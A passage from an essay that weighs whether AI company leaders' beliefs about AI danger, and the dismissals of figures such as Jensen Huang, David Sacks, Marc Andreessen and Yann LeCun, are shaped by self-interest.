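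AI leaders' belief that the world needs them in particular to build AI is more likely to be motivated than their belief that AI is dangerous. Believing they are needed brings them money, fame and a clear conscience, and nobody can check whether they are right, because nobody can see what would have happened if Anthropic or OpenAI had never existed. The belief that AI might kill everyone is unpleasant and has no obvious benefit for someone who could be running an ordinary software company.

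A small bias could also change a founder's decision about whether to start an AI company. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 15% if a careful one does. A careful founder with a 30% chance of getting there first would reduce the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. But if adding a competitor makes everyone hurry and raises the risk by two points, the founder should stay out. If the founder overrates the company's carefulness and thinks it would bring the risk down to 10%, the benefit appears to be 0.3 × 10, or three points. That is more than the two points of added risk, so starting the company seems to make catastrophe less likely.

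The history of the industry suggests that people do make this mistake. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic after years of arguments over safety. Musk then founded xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. If all these founders think their own company is the most careful, at most one of them can be right. They are a little like the students in the bargaining experiments, who expected self-serving bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

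But one of them may be right. The argument also only requires a company to be more careful than whoever would have replaced it, and that could be true of several companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei replies that the risk depends on how developers build AI, so people are wrong to picture it as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. That is a fair point about AI in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has reduced the risk by more than it has added by hurrying everyone else.

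The earlier-record test gives Amodei less support here. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and only then understood how serious the risks were. He was therefore already working on AI when he had to decide whether to work on it at all. In 2013, according to MIRI's summary, he thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. Someone who still believed that might have chosen to campaign instead of building AI. Events since then have given him good reasons to be more pessimistic about this, but his career also required that change of mind.

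David Krueger, an AI researcher who has warned about the danger himself, gave Canada's parliament a similar account of the leaders. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the worry is decades old. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are scared of what they are a few years from building. He believes they want something to stop the race but generally don't think anything can.

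### People who say there is no danger

People who dismiss the danger have incentives too, and some of them are larger. Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, so a real slowdown would cost it a great deal of money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave, and that he had never worried about it. The same article describes him telling an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a rule that would make little sense if AI were like a microwave.

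Huang probably believes most of what he says. But he has run Nvidia since 1993, so there is no record of his views from before he had chips to sell. On this test, the evidence for his sincerity is weaker than the evidence for Amodei's or Legg's. More than half of the researchers in Grace's survey put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so Huang's claim that he has never worried needs at least as much explanation as an estimate of 25%.

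In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The New York Times reported the following month that Sacks, a venture capitalist, had kept stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI, many of which would benefit from light regulation. He denied having a conflict of interest. His accusation could still be right, but he offered little evidence of what anyone at Anthropic privately thought.

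Fear of regulation has influenced those who play down the dangers of AI from early on. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about those dangers. Zuckerberg brought some of his researchers, including LeCun. According to Metz, he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. That gave him a commercial reason to play down the danger, though he may also have thought it was imaginary.

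In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs many AI companies, used the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to argue that some warnings about AI are self-interested. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was evil, while bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition. He added that anyone who earns a salary for spreading fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too.

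The comparison to bootleggers and Baptists is useful, but it assumes that each person is motivated by either belief or profit, when the same person can have both motives. Someone who fears AI and would also profit from regulating it only has to persuade himself that the profitable rule is the safe one, which is how motivated belief usually works. The leaked bill may be an example.

The comparison applies equally well to opponents of regulation. Some sincerely think that regulation would delay cures for diseases, and investors in AI profit from their campaign. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have, out of self-interest, been promoting the claim that AI safety is a plot. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than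 $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. So while Altman was warning about AI, Brockman was paying to oppose many of the people who wanted to regulate it.

In 2025 someone asked LeCun on social media whether Amodei was a doomer or was hyping AI. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer but kept working on AGI, so he must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex" and think that only he could be trusted with AI. LeCun concluded that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

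The charge of dishonesty is the easiest to check and the least convincing, given what Amodei was telling his colleagues in 2017. The charge of a superiority complex is more plausible, though it also applies to most people who have founded an AI company to protect the world from other AI companies. Delusion is harder to judge, because it depends on how dangerous AI really is. LeCun isn't the ideal person to judge that, since he has repeatedly underestimated language models and his company's success depends on their limits.
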